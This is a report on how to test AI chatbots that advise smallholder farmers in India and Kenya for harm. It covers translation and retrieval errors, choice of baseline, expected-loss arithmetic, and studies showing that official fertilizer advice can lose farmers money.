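# Testing AI farm advisers for harm to smallholder farmers

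## Farm advice for smallholders and the arrival of AI advisers

An AI farm adviser is a system that uses AI to give farmers advice or forecasts. Most are chatbots that take questions by voice or text; some send automated messages. Since 2023, governments, charities and companies have offered these systems to smallholder farmers in India, Kenya and several other countries, mainly because farm experts are scarce there and phones are common. But a farmer who acts on a wrong answer can lose a season's crop, and one system can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people before anyone notices. Testing an adviser for harm means finding out how often it goes wrong, how badly and for whom, before many farmers depend on it.

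### Smallholder farmers and what they decide

A smallholder farmer works a small plot, often under two hectares (about five acres), mainly with family labour. Most of the world's more than 570 million farms fit that description, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), a report on pilot projects in Kenya and India.

A smallholder makes many decisions each season and can reverse very few of them. She picks a crop and a seed variety. She judges whether the first rain is the real start of the season, because if the seed sprouts and then dries out, she loses the money she spent on it. She buys fertilizer or decides she can't afford it. Mid-season, she has to work out what is eating the leaves and whether a spray is worth its price. At harvest, she chooses between selling immediately, when her neighbours are selling too,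 and storing the crop in the hope of a better price.

Smallholders have little margin for error. For a small farmer in the southern Indian state of Kerala, a few days of unexpected rain or a sudden pest outbreak can make the difference between profit and loss, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Farmers in rich countries have more support in bad years. Pethe's *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (2026) notes that farmers in the United States can draw on federal crop insurance, public soil surveys and a credit system built for farming. India also has a national crop insurance scheme, which had paid 1.96 trillion rupees in claims by December 2025, according to a government factsheet, the Press Information Bureau's *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026). Elsewhere, a failed crop often means debt or less to eat.

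Good advice also helps less when farmers lack the money to follow it. Pethe describes a Kenyan maize farmer whose chat app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar that devastates maize across Africa, but recommends a chemical spray she can't afford.

### Who advises farmers now

Organized farm advice is called extension. Traditionally, a government or charity employs field agents who visit villages, look at crops and pass on what research stations have learned. There are too few agents. By Pethe's figures, India has about 200,000 public agents, or one for roughly 1,150 farmers, and Kenya has 3,000 to 5,000, or one for about 5,000 farmers. The benchmarks he cites are one for 750 and one for 400. Estimates for Kenya vary widely. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) gives a range from 1,000 farmers per agent, the official figure from 2012, to 5,000. With 5,000 farmers,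 an agent who saw ten every working day would need about two years to meet each of them once.

Government agents reach only about a tenth of Indian farm households, and Pethe reports that they are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. They also tend not to reach women, farmers on dry land and people in remote areas.

Other advisers fill part of the gap. Of these, many farmers most often see the dealer who sells seed, fertilizer and pesticide. He is nearby, he knows the district, and his income depends on what he recommends. Farmers also rely on neighbours and relatives. Kenya has tried to organize this kind of advice through "lead farmers", who are chosen for experience and leadership and who each pass on what they learn from agents to between 15 and 30 others. Even with all these sources, only about 42% of Indian farm households got technical advice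 from anyone during the main season of 2019.

Broadcasts reach more farmers, but their advice suits each farm less well. Pethe remembers the Indian television programme *Krishi Darshan* as dull and hard to act on, with one set of tips for the whole country, and radio has the same limits. Text messages are cheap, at about two US cents each in one Kenyan programme for sugarcane growers, but someone has to write every message in advance and farmers usually can't reply with questions. Digital Green, a non-profit that films local farmers demonstrating a technique, cut the cost of getting one farmer to adopt one practice from about $35 to $3.50. However, good local videos take effort to make, and someone still has to run the screenings.

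Phone lines staffed by human experts come closest to what AI advisers are meant to provide. India has the Kisan Call Centres and Kisan Sarathi, which connects farmers to specialists by voice, video or chat in 13 regional languages, according to the Press Information Bureau. These services are limited by the number of specialists available. An AI adviser removes that limit by replacing the specialist, who might have asked which field the caller meant.

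### How an AI adviser builds an answer

Collis and colleagues follow one question through a typical system. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, where the rains are late, phones the service and asks in Swahili when to plant. She hears a spoken reply five to eight seconds later, after at least four AI models have run, each working on the output of the one before.

First, a speech recognition model turns the recording into text. Background noise, dialect and farm vocabulary all cause errors at this step. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as something like *mushraum*, and one pilot's software transcribed this as *machchharon*, which the next model translated as "mosquitoes". The system then searched for the wrong thing and gave the grower an irrelevant answer.

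The next step is translation, since most good farming material is in English and most advisers do their main work in English. Hindi speakers may spell the word for paddy rice *dhaan* or *dhan*, and two of the best translation systems available to the pilots translate some of these spellings as "money". Translation is worse for smaller languages. For Gikuyu, a major language of central Kenya, Digital Green and two partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and built the best speech recognition model then available. When they connected that model to a translation system, quality fell sharply, probably because different models write the mark over some Gikuyu vowels differently, and these small differences changed the translation. A native speaker can sort out such problems. This is a good reason to test the whole chain, since each part had seemed usable on its own.

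Once the question is in English, the system classifies it. In Embu, it has to recognize that the question is about beans and that the answer depends on the weather, and then request a forecast from an outside provider. It may pick the wrong crop or location. The forecast may also be wrong, and the rest of the answer depends on it.

In the next step, retrieval, the system searches a library of documents for relevant passages, in this case planting calendars for beans in Kenya. It passes them to a language model, an AI system trained on text, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The pilots' libraries held from dozens of sources to more than a hundred, mostly manuals and guidelines from research institutes and government agencies. Qualified staff had to check these by hand and remove outdated or irrelevant material. A search can miss the right passage,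 find one written for another region, or find nothing because the library doesn't cover the crop.

The language model then drafts the reply from the question, the forecast and the retrieved passages. It can misread a passage or add a detail that appears in none of them, which researchers call hallucination. Retrieval reduces this risk and leaves a record that staff can use to trace errors, but Collis and colleagues say it is "not a full safety mechanism".

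Safety rules are meant to catch errors that the rest of the system misses, for instance by blocking any mention of a banned pesticide. It is often hard to tell how strictly a given adviser applies them. Collis and colleagues list four main modules for this part of the system, and none is a dedicated safety check. In the Kenyan dairy material that Singh and colleagues describe, the list of banned products is a table in the same library as training manuals and posters about cow housing. The table protects a farmer only if it is up to date and the search finds it. A ban list also would not stop an answer that recommends a legal product at ten times the right dose.

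Finally, the system translates the draft into Swahili and a speech model reads it aloud. Both steps can garble a number or a product name, and a caller has no text to check. Phone replies also have to be short, so they can easily leave out the conditions on the advice (plant now *if* the soil is moist, spray *unless* the crop is flowering). In a survey of more than 800 users of the pilots, about a third said the information was not easy to understand, and the problem was worse among people with less schooling.

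Small error rates add up along such a chain. Suppose there are seven steps, counting translation twice, and each goes right 97 times in 100, independently of the others. The chance that all seven do is 0.97⁷, or about 81%, so roughly one call in five would contain a fault. The 97 is invented, and many faults do no damage. A good language model can sometimes recover the right meaning from a garbled question. But when an early step fails and no later step corrects it, the farmer gets a fluent, well-sourced answer to a question she didn't ask.

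Many farmers now send a photograph of a sick plant, so a model has to identify the disease before the search can begin.

### How many farmers the services reach

Digital Green's FarmerChat started in Kenya in October 2023. In 2024, Singh and colleagues counted just over 15,000 farmers using it in four countries. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports that it had more than a million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil by February 2026, and cites a survey in which 70% of farmers had applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. To keep costs down, the service relies on small OpenAI models such as GPT-4o Mini, with extra training for the task. A good test score for the best model on the market is therefore little evidence of how well the cheaper model that answers farmers would do.

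Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that most users' questions concern pests and diseases, fertilizer, what to do at a given stage of the crop, the weather, sick livestock, and when to sell and at what price. Many users describe symptoms or upload a picture, then ask about treatment. A large share of the questions therefore lead to a decision about what to put on a crop, where a mistake can be expensive or poisonous.

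India's national service is Bharat-VISTAAR, which the government launched in February 2026 in Hindi and English. It combines material from the national agricultural research council, the weather office and state farm departments, and farmers can use it through an app, a website, a chatbot or a phone call. Tech Observer reports that the phone number, 155261, connects callers to an AI voice assistant, so farmers do not need a smartphone. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government think tank NITI Aayog, lists 140 million farmers as connected, which can only describe the intended audience. By July 2026, the service had reached over 300,000 farmers and answered more than 7.2 million questions, according to the Press Information Bureau. That is about 24 questions per farmer in some five months, so either these farmers use the service heavily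 or the two totals cover different groups of people. In August, a minister told the upper house of parliament that the government had made no specific assessment of AI's overall effect on farming, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

Bharat-VISTAAR is still expanding. On 12 November 2026 the southern state of Telangana signed an agreement to bring it to farmers in Telugu, the main local language. According to the Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), a state portal and app are due within about three weeks and a WhatsApp chatbot within two months, with the state's own schemes and farm department circulars to be added in stages over the following six months to a year. On this timetable, farmers will get answers in Telugu well before officials finish adding Telangana's own rules.

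Maharashtra, in western India, has a separate chatbot called MahaVISTAAR. The World Bank reports that people downloaded it more than three million times in a few months, though downloads don't show how many people use it. The chatbot shows farmers the source of each answer, so a sceptical user can check the source if she reads well enough and has the time.

The pilots that Collis and colleagues describe belong to the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) Initiative, which the Gates Foundation funds and the German development agency GIZ runs. Five teams built advisers for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025. One built FarmerChat; another, under the International Rice Research Institute, worked only in Bihar; a third built on an existing phone service in both places; a fourth designed its tool for women farmers and extension agents; and the last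 offered Kenyan farmers a WhatsApp chatbot after a trial with 150 users in Malawi. These projects are small next to the national services, but their developers have published far more about what went wrong. Users in the 800-farmer survey were satisfied, more so than with most digital farm services. That is encouraging about convenience and trust, but it can't settle whether the advice was right, since a farmer may not learn that until harvest, if ever. Those surveyed were also an unusual group of smallholders, as 30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification.

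Plain messages still reach far more farmers than any chatbot. In 2025 an Indian government pilot texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers, according to the Press Information Bureau. At that scale three kinds of fault matter most. Locally wrong advice is sound in general but wrong for a given field, season, market or country's rules. Overconfidence means stating or implying more certainty than the record justifies, as when a service gives a planting date without saying how uncertain the underlying forecast is. Correlated errors affect many farmers at once because they all rely on the same system, or on different systems that share a model or a set of documents.

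## What counts as harm from advice

An adviser harms a farmer if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it, whether in money, health, the state of her land or the risks she runs. A wrong answer can be harmless, for example if a chatbot attributes mite damage to a fungus but the farmer ignores it and asks her neighbour instead.

Harm is also different from bad luck. Suppose a service puts the chance of continued rain at 90%, the farmer plants, and the rain stops. If 90% was the right figure and she understood it, she made a sound choice and lost. Counting her loss as harm would mean faulting even accurate forecasters, since a 90% forecast should fail one time in ten. Good luck can also hide harm. An adviser that tells her to plant after the first shower, without basing the advice on a forecast, has exposed her to a risk even if the rain continues and she does well. Evaluators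 therefore have to judge whether advice left her worse off across the range of seasons that could have followed, although they see only one of them.

### Choosing the baseline

Two formal accounts define harm by comparison with a default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an event causes harm when it causes an outcome with lower utility, meaning lower value for the person concerned, than some default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires anyone who asks whether an action was harmful to name the default first, which need not be "do nothing", but it offers no general method for choosing one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* accepts that people may disagree about the default and treats this as a feature of the definition rather than a flaw.

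For farm advice, the natural default is baseline advice, meaning what the farmer would have heard or done without the AI adviser. For many farmers, that is a pesticide dealer's advice. Struelens, Rivera and colleagues (2022) measured the quality of this advice in *Pesticide misuse among small Andean farmers stems from pervasive misinformation by retailers*. Farmers and agronomy students posed as customers in 1,489 visits to dealers in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Each showed the dealer a photograph of a common local pest, described an invented field, and asked what to buy and how much to use. Researchers questioned the customers straight afterwards and compared the dealers' answers with the products' official data sheets. Only 11.8% of the recommendations were right at every step. About 23% of dealers misidentified the pest, and 49% recommended the wrong product for it. A third of the doses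 that the researchers could check were too high, and the worst were eight times the upper limit.

The 88% figure is the share of advice that was wrong, and the study didn't measure how much of it did harm. The researchers generally counted a product as wrong unless a data sheet listed both the crop and the pest. For many minor crops no data sheet does, so a seller who gave sensible advice from experience could be marked wrong. Some of the wrong products may have worked, some probably wasted the buyer's money, and some were dangerous.

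Almost any chatbot will look good compared with dealers this unreliable. The comparison is fair for testing whether the chatbot harms a farmer who would otherwise have gone to the dealer. A government deciding how to spend its money should instead compare the chatbot with the best service it could buy for the same sum.

A forecast needs to be compared with a baseline that includes what the farmer can see for herself. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind India's 2025 monsoon messages. For one area at about 18° north, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If the rains haven't started by then, farmers there know it, and the same record adjusted for that gives a 42% chance. A new model could easily beat the 9% baseline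 and still be worse than what farmers already knew.

An adviser can also do harm by failing to give advice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* treats a failure to act as a possible cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. A farmer whose app promises storm warnings may stop listening to the radio forecast, which leaves her worse off if the app sends nothing before a storm. An evaluator who scores only the answers an adviser gives would miss this harm.

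### Adding up the expected loss

For a whole population, the calculation is:

*expected loss = farmers asking × share of harmful answers × uptake × loss per case*

Uptake is the share of farmers who act on the advice they receive. An answer is harmful here if following it would leave a farmer worse off than acting on no advice. The evaluator calculates this figure for the AI adviser, then subtracts the same figure for baseline advice. All numbers in the following example are invented.

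| | Farmers asking | Harmful answers | Uptake | Loss per case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 100,000 | 2% | 40% | $60 | $48,000 |
| Dealers, if every farmer would have asked one | 100,000 | 5% | 60% | $60 | $180,000 |
| Dealers, if 70,000 farmers would have asked nobody | 30,000 | 5% | 60% | $60 | $54,000 |

If all the farmers would otherwise have gone to a dealer, the AI adviser reduces expected losses by $132,000. If 70,000 of them would have asked nobody, the same adviser reduces expected losses by only $6,000. In the first case, it would do as much damage as the dealers if 7.5% of its answers were harmful. In the second, the break-even rate is 2.25%, and an evaluator who found ten harmful answers in a sample of 500 could not be confident that the true rate was below that. The test therefore needs both a survey of where farmers get advice now and a check of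 the chatbot's answers.

The calculation also assumes that farmers follow harmful answers as often as good ones. But they will probably reject absurd answers, so plausible errors cause most of the harm.

Expected loss leaves out benefits. An adviser that refused every question would have an expected loss of zero and be useless. If one in ten of the 40,000 farmers who act on the AI adviser's answers gained $30, the total gain would be $120,000, well above the $48,000 loss. Whoever decides whether to offer the service needs both figures, reported separately because the farmers who gain and the farmers who lose are mostly different people.

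### What one season can show

Aitken and colleagues show mathematically that giving forecasts to some farmers at random and comparing incomes after the harvest can mislead about the real losses, and they show what to measure instead. In their model, each farmer chooses what is best for her, given the weather she expects and circumstances only she knows, such as her savings or whether she can irrigate. The forecaster sends probabilities and gives no individual advice. A forecast is "useful" if it leaves no farmer worse off in expectation and at least one better off. The first two of their six propositions, on giving probabilities and including what farmers already know, are covered later in the discussion of overconfidence. The other four concern measurement.

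Proposition 3 is that a trial in a single season cannot, in general, reveal the average value of a forecast, however many farmers take part. The paper's example is a regional flood, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. The forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, precautions cost $10, and they save $50 if the flood comes. On average, a farmer who takes them gains 0.8 × $50 − $10 = $30. But a single season has only one outcome. If the flood comes, the forecast seems to have been worth $40 per farmer, and if it doesn't, the forecast seems to have cost each farmer $10. Adding farmers narrows the margin of error around whichever figure the trial produces, but doesn't bring that figure closer to $30, because they all had the same weather. The remedy is to pool results from many years and regions, which is slow and expensive.

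Proposition 4 is that a forecast can make farmers better off while lowering their average income. The proof is a worked example about drought insurance. A farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which comes one year in ten. With insurance she earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. The example represents her aversion to risk by setting her utility to the square root of her income, so the first few units count for much more than the last few. Without a forecast, insurance isn't worth buying because it lowers her average income from 90 to 74.5 and her average utility from 9 to 8.5.

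Now she gets a forecast that correctly rules out a drought in four years out of five and puts the chance at 50% in the fifth. She buys insurance only in years with a warning. Her average income falls slightly, from 90 to 89.7, because insurance is expensive. Her average utility rises from 9 to 9.3, because she is insured in every drought and never has a year with no income. A researcher who measured only income would conclude that the forecast had harmed her.

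Propositions 5 and 6 show how measuring decisions can solve this problem. A farmer who is doing the best she can will change her plan only if the new plan looks better under the new probabilities. If those probabilities are right, the new plan is better on average. So at least as many farmers benefit from a forecasting service as can be expected to change a decision after any one forecast (Proposition 5). Decisions are also easier to measure than incomes, which depend on many other things. For any statistical test based on payoffs, there is one based on decisions that is at least as good at detecting whether the forecasts help anyone (Proposition 6).

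Changed decisions are a sign that a forecast helped farmers only if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, it includes the weather information that farmers assume it includes, and farmers understand it correctly. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, give a hypothetical case in which the last condition fails. An agency announces a 90% chance of rain in the next week. Farmers take this to mean a lot of rain, when it may mean a near-certain drizzle, and spend money protecting their fields from a flood. A researcher who counted changed decisions would report a success, even though every change was a mistake. Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend testing farmers' understanding of a message with focus groups and trial versions before sending it out.

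The result about decisions probably doesn't carry over to a chatbot. The proof works because the farmer knows her own circumstances and uses the forecast to choose for herself. A farmer who asks a chatbot which spray to buy, and how much to mix in a tank, is asking because she can't work it out. If she follows the answer, her changed decision shows only that she trusted the chatbot. She would also have followed an answer with ten times the right dose. The expected-loss calculation counts changed decisions as uptake, and higher uptake increases the expected loss from a harmful answer. The result fits better when a chatbot lays out options with their costs and accurate odds and leaves the choice to her.

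The warnings about yields and income do apply to chatbots. A chatbot's users also share a season's weather, and they too may gain from advice that lowers their average income. Neither a good harvest nor high uptake shows that a chatbot's advice is safe, so someone has to check the advice itself.

### Why a more accurate adviser can still do harm

Developers can often show that their system beats the available alternatives on accuracy. To get from there to the claim that it does no harm takes several steps:

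1. The AI adviser gives wrong answers less often than the baseline.
2. Fewer wrong answers mean smaller losses.
3. If total losses fall, no group of farmers ends up worse off.
4. A correct answer does not harm the farmer who follows it.
5. Nobody loses except farmers who use the adviser.

A developer can test the first of these directly. The rest are usually left unstated, and each can be false.

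An adviser that makes fewer errors can still cause larger losses if each error costs more. Suppose 1,000 farmers follow each of two advisers. The first is wrong 5% of the time and each error costs $20, for a total of $1,000. The second is wrong 1% of the time, but each error costs $300, for a total of $3,000.

The same total loss can do more harm when it falls on one household than when many share it. Under the square-root rule from the insurance example, if ten households each earn 100 and each loses 10, their combined utility falls by about 5. If one household loses all 100 and the others lose nothing, it falls by 10.

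Ordinary farm advice can carry this kind of risk. In *Consumption risk, technology adoption and poverty traps*, Dercon and Christiaensen (2007) surveyed almost 1,500 rural Ethiopian households four times between 1994 and 1999. They estimated what an average cereal plot would earn with and without fertilizer at different levels of rainfall. The table gives these returns in birr per hectare, after subtracting the cost of the fertilizer.

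| Rainfall, as a percentile of past years | Without fertilizer | With fertilizer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th (very dry) | 793 | 544 | −249 |
| 30th | 1,423 | 1,388 | −35 |
| 50th (median) | 1,601 | 1,740 | +139 |
| 70th | 1,536 | 1,437 | −99 |
| 90th (very wet) | 1,509 | 1,365 | −144 |

With median rain, fertilizer raised the harvest by about 24%. In a very dry year it added almost nothing, and the farmer still had to pay for it. Few of the plots had extreme rainfall, so the estimates in the top and bottom rows are rough. Most agronomists would mark "use fertilizer" as correct advice, but at these prices fertilizer lost money except in years with fairly normal rainfall.

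Many of these farmers bought fertilizer on credit. Dercon and Christiaensen cite a survey in which a fifth of farmers had not fully repaid their fertilizer loans, mostly because the harvest had failed. Some went to prison and others had to sell livestock or food. Unsurprisingly, households whose consumption would fall lowest if the rains were poor used less fertilizer, even after the researchers accounted for livestock, lasting differences between households and conditions in each village. A chatbot built to raise yields would try to persuade such a farmer to use more fertilizer, even though she may have judged her position correctly.

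A large loss can also outlast the season. In *Why do people stay poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2021) studied 6,000 very poor households in rural Bangladesh over 11 years, after a programme had given cows to some of them by lot. Households that started above a certain level of assets acquired more and moved from casual labour into small livestock businesses. Those below it slid back into poverty. Economists call this a poverty trap. The study examined gifts, not losses from bad advice, but if the threshold works in both directions, a farmer who sells her only cow to repay a fertilizer loan may lose far more than the price of the cow. This is a good reason to count separately the errors that could destroy a crop, poison someone or cost a large part of a season's income.

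**Lower total losses don't mean that nobody is worse off.** In the invented example above, the AI adviser cut expected losses from advice by $6,000 when 70,000 farmers would otherwise have asked nobody. Those farmers' losses from advice rose from zero to $33,600, while losses among the other 30,000, who would otherwise have followed dealers, fell from $54,000 to $14,400. The 70,000 may still gain overall from good answers, but the total doesn't show whether they do. Aitken and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring that a useful forecast leave no farmer worse off in expectation. Field trials that report only an average effect can also hide harm to some farmers.

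**A correct answer can cause harm.** Pesticides are the clearest example. A chatbot can identify the pest, choose a registered product and give the dose on the label, and the farmer can still poison herself if she mixes the pesticide with bare hands. In a survey near Lake Tana in Ethiopia, *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices (KAPs) on agrochemical use in small-scale farmers*, 95% of farmers knew that pesticides can damage human health, but only 26.4% understood and followed safe handling practices. Two-thirds had no training in applying pesticides, and about half could not read.

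*Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2026) estimates that there are 402 to 433 million accidental poisonings a year, including around 11,000 deaths. All four authors work for the Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, and in 2024 a journal retracted their earlier estimate of 385 million. According to the *Retraction Note* (2024), they had treated some answers about whether people had *ever* been poisoned as if they were yearly figures. They rejected the criticism, and checked their new estimate without the disputed surveys. The total is still best read as a rough indication that non-fatal poisoning is common, and a trial that measures only yields would miss it.

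An adviser can reduce this danger without becoming more accurate in the usual sense. Struelens and colleagues built a simple model that always picked the least toxic product suited to the crop and pest, and it never had to recommend one from the most toxic class of pesticides. A scoring system that marks every registered product as equally correct gives developers no reason to favour the less toxic ones.

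Bad advice about pesticides can harm people who never used the adviser. Struelens and colleagues list contaminated food, soil and water among the consequences of growing pesticide use, along with the loss of pollinators and of insects that eat pests. Wrong doses also help pests become resistant, and resistant pests spread to other farms. *Patterns of pesticide usage in agriculture in rural Tanzania* calls for agricultural and health programmes to work together because farm spraying bears on insecticide resistance in the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Aitken and colleagues exclude all such effects by assuming that one farmer's decision never changes another's payoff. That assumption is reasonable for choosing a planting date on a single farm, but much less so for spraying.

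Damage to a farmer's own soil is hard to detect because it can build up over years while each harvest still looks normal. A chatbot trial is unlikely to run that long. Evaluators can instead record which products the adviser recommends, how toxic they are, and how often it suggests spraying when the farmer could safely wait.

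## Why correct general advice can be wrong for a particular field

Some farm advice is wrong on every farm. An agronomist can reject advice to use weedkiller against fall armyworm without knowing who asked. Other advice is too vague to be false. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts "apply fertilizer appropriately", the kind of answer language models tend to give, with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting.

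A precise instruction is more useful than a vague one, but it can be locally wrong, meaning that it is right for many fields but wastes money on the one in question. Training a chatbot to be specific therefore gives it more chances to make this error. To spot such errors, an evaluator has to know about the particular field as well as agronomy.

*AgriRegion* (Fanuel, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contextual hallucination" for both made-up facts and advice that works in one region but fails badly in another. The two need different checks. An evaluator can catch many made-up facts by comparing the answer with its source documents, but this comparison can miss locally wrong advice, which often comes from a sound document written for somewhere else.

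### The official fertilizer package in western Kenya

In the best-documented case, Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended hybrid seed and fertilizer for maize because they had raised yields by 40% to 100% on experimental farms. Most farmers in Busia, a poor district in western Kenya, used neither. In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested whether the package was profitable on ordinary farms.

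A Dutch charity, International Child Support, ran six trials over three years from July 2000. It picked farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools. On each farm, its staff measured out three small adjacent plots and randomly chose what each would get. In the first trials, one plot received a nitrogen fertilizer, spread when the maize was knee-high. Another received the full official package, which added hybrid seed and a second fertilizer at planting. On the third, the farmer planted her usual seed without fertilizer. Later trials compared different doses of the knee-high fertilizer, measured in teaspoons per planting hole. The charity paid for all the inputs, helped to apply them and weighed the harvest.

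The return in this table is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, as a percentage of that cost.

| Treatment | Plots | Average rise in yield | Average return | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 112 | 28% | 4.8% | −27.7% |
| ½ teaspoon | 202 | 48% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| 1 teaspoon (official dose) | 274 | 63% | −10.8% | −16.9% |
| Full official package | 85 | 91% | −38.9% | −49.4% |

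The package produced the biggest harvests but also lost the most money. On the average plot, every 100 shillings spent on seed and fertilizer produced extra maize worth about 61 shillings. The ministry was right about yields, since the gains on farmers' own land matched those on the experimental farms. An evaluator who scored the advice by yield alone would have ranked the package first.

The package lost money because each additional spoonful of fertilizer costs the same but adds less maize. Suppose the half-teaspoon dose costs 100 shillings for a given area. By the averages in the table, it brings in extra maize worth 136 shillings. A full teaspoon costs 200 and brings in about 178, so the second half-teaspoon adds only 42 shillings of maize for another 100. These figures are rough because the two doses were not always tested on the same farms. The package also added the cost of seed and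 planting fertilizer. Duflo and colleagues think it may still be profitable for farmers who can provide other inputs that go with it.

They valued the maize at its price just before the next harvest, when it is scarce, because most of these farmers buy maize then. This favoured the package, and anyone who sold straight after harvest would have done worse. The loss on the full package is too large to put down to chance. The small loss on the one-teaspoon dose could be chance, and the quarter-teaspoon figure is too imprecise to conclude much from.

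Some extension agents already recommended half a teaspoon, the only dose that was clearly profitable. It would have raised net income from maize by about 15% on an average farm. A chatbot that searched only official manuals would have recommended a full teaspoon.

Duflo and colleagues found little evidence that returns differed from plot to plot. Education, land and past use of fertilizer explained almost none of the variation in returns. On this evidence, the package was wrong for the whole district. But results from such small plots are noisy, which could have hidden real differences between farms.

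### Soil, rain and prices

In *State-conditional Fertilizer Yield Response on Western Kenyan Farms*, Marenya and Barrett (2009) studied maize plots in the same part of the country and did find large differences. Fertilizer was profitable on average, but it lost money on about a third of plots because the soil had too little organic matter. Organic matter, mostly decayed plants and manure, helps soil hold water and nutrients, and without enough of it maize responds poorly to nitrogen fertilizer. Poorer farmers most often worked these soils, so advice to buy fertilizer was most often wrong for them.

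A farmer may also waste much of what she spends on fertilizer if her soil is acid and she hasn't limed it. Aluminium dissolves in acid soil and stunts the roots, and phosphorus binds to the soil in forms that plants can't take up. Lime corrects the acidity.

Soils also lack different nutrients, even within one district. UC Davis' *Targeted Soil Recommendations May Improve Smallholder Yields in Tanzania* describes 2014 soil tests of the main maize plots on 1,100 farms in Morogoro District, Tanzania. The government recommended two fertilizers that supply nitrogen and phosphorus, but only 5% of the fields lacked just those two nutrients. Most needed nitrogen and sulfur, which would have cost about $29 for half an acre, compared with $35 for the official mixture. The fields fell into eight groups with different needs, so the farmer's district alone wouldn't be enough for a chatbot to identify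 the right fertilizer. The soil tests don't show how much more maize the better-matched fertilizer would have produced.

Rain changes the answer too, as the Ethiopian figures for dry and wet years showed. All these influences come together in one calculation:

*gain per hectare = nitrogen applied × (extra maize per kg of nitrogen × maize price − nitrogen price)*

*Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2021) reports survey estimates from Nigeria and other African countries that range from 8 to 25 kg of extra maize per kg of nitrogen. The example below uses two values from that range, with invented prices of $2.50 per kg of nitrogen and $0.25 per kg of maize. Each farmer spends $125 to apply 50 kg of nitrogen to one hectare.

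| Plot | Extra maize per kg of nitrogen | Extra maize | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good soil | 20 kg | 1,000 kg | $250 | +$125 |
| Worn-out soil | 8 kg | 400 kg | $100 | −$25 |
| Good soil, maize at half the price | 20 kg | 1,000 kg | $125 | $0 |

Fertilizer increases the harvest in all three cases, but it makes money in only one. At the original prices, a farmer breaks even if each kilogram of nitrogen produces 10 kg of maize. She can tell a chatbot what maize sells for, but she probably doesn't know how her soil will respond to nitrogen. Documents can be misleading about that response. Oyinbo and colleagues note that trials managed by researchers have produced more than 40 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen. A chatbot that relied on those trials would predict a gain of $375 on either plot.

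Small price changes can determine whether fertilizer is worth buying. *The Role of Active Soil Carbon*, a study of Tanzanian maize plots, estimated where the extra maize would be worth more than one and a half times the cost of the fertilizer. Under its most optimistic assumptions about yields, 71% of the sample met that standard. When maize was a fifth cheaper relative to nitrogen, only 30% did. A recommended dose can therefore go out of date between seasons, even if the soil and the crop haven't changed.

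### Timing, money, rules and names

The right treatment also depends on the variety and the age of the crop. A rice variety that ripens in 100 days generally needs its last dose of urea earlier than one that takes 150. Some herbicides are safe if the farmer sprays before the crop comes up, but damage it if she sprays a few weeks later.

Sound advice can also require money or labour that a household doesn't have. Collis and colleagues report that in the Kenyan and Indian pilots, half of the surveyed farmers who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the inputs. Ignoring such advice costs a farmer nothing directly, but she may be harmed if she borrows to follow it or follows only the part she can afford, for instance by buying expensive seed and then having no money left for fertilizer. Similarly, a household may not have the labour to follow advice to weed three times if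 its adults work for wages during the weeding season.

Pesticide rules differ by country, and the language of a question doesn't reliably show which country's rules apply. Swahili speakers farm in both Kenya and Tanzania, and Bengali speakers in both Bangladesh and India. Searching a library of manuals doesn't solve this. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary text search can't check whether a country has registered an ingredient for a given crop and growth stage.

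Units are another source of error. A farmer who applies a per-hectare dose to one acre uses about two and a half times too much. In western Kenya people measure maize by the *goro-goro*, a tin that holds about 2 kg, so a chatbot that mistook a price per tin for a price per kilogram would estimate the crop's value at twice the correct amount. Local crop names can also cause errors. In Nigeria "guinea corn" means sorghum, and a system that mistook it for maize might recommend nicosulfuron, a maize herbicide that kills most sorghum.

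### Farmers with good reason to refuse

Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, suggests that some Kenyan farmers don't plant hybrid maize because it doesn't pay for them. Extension workers often blame ignorance when few farmers use a profitable technology, but few of the farmers Suri studied could have been unaware of hybrid maize. In surveys that followed households across the country's maize areas from 1996 to 2004, about 90% had planted it at some point, typically for the first time almost 20 years earlier. Yet at least 30% switched into or out of hybrid seed between one survey and the next.

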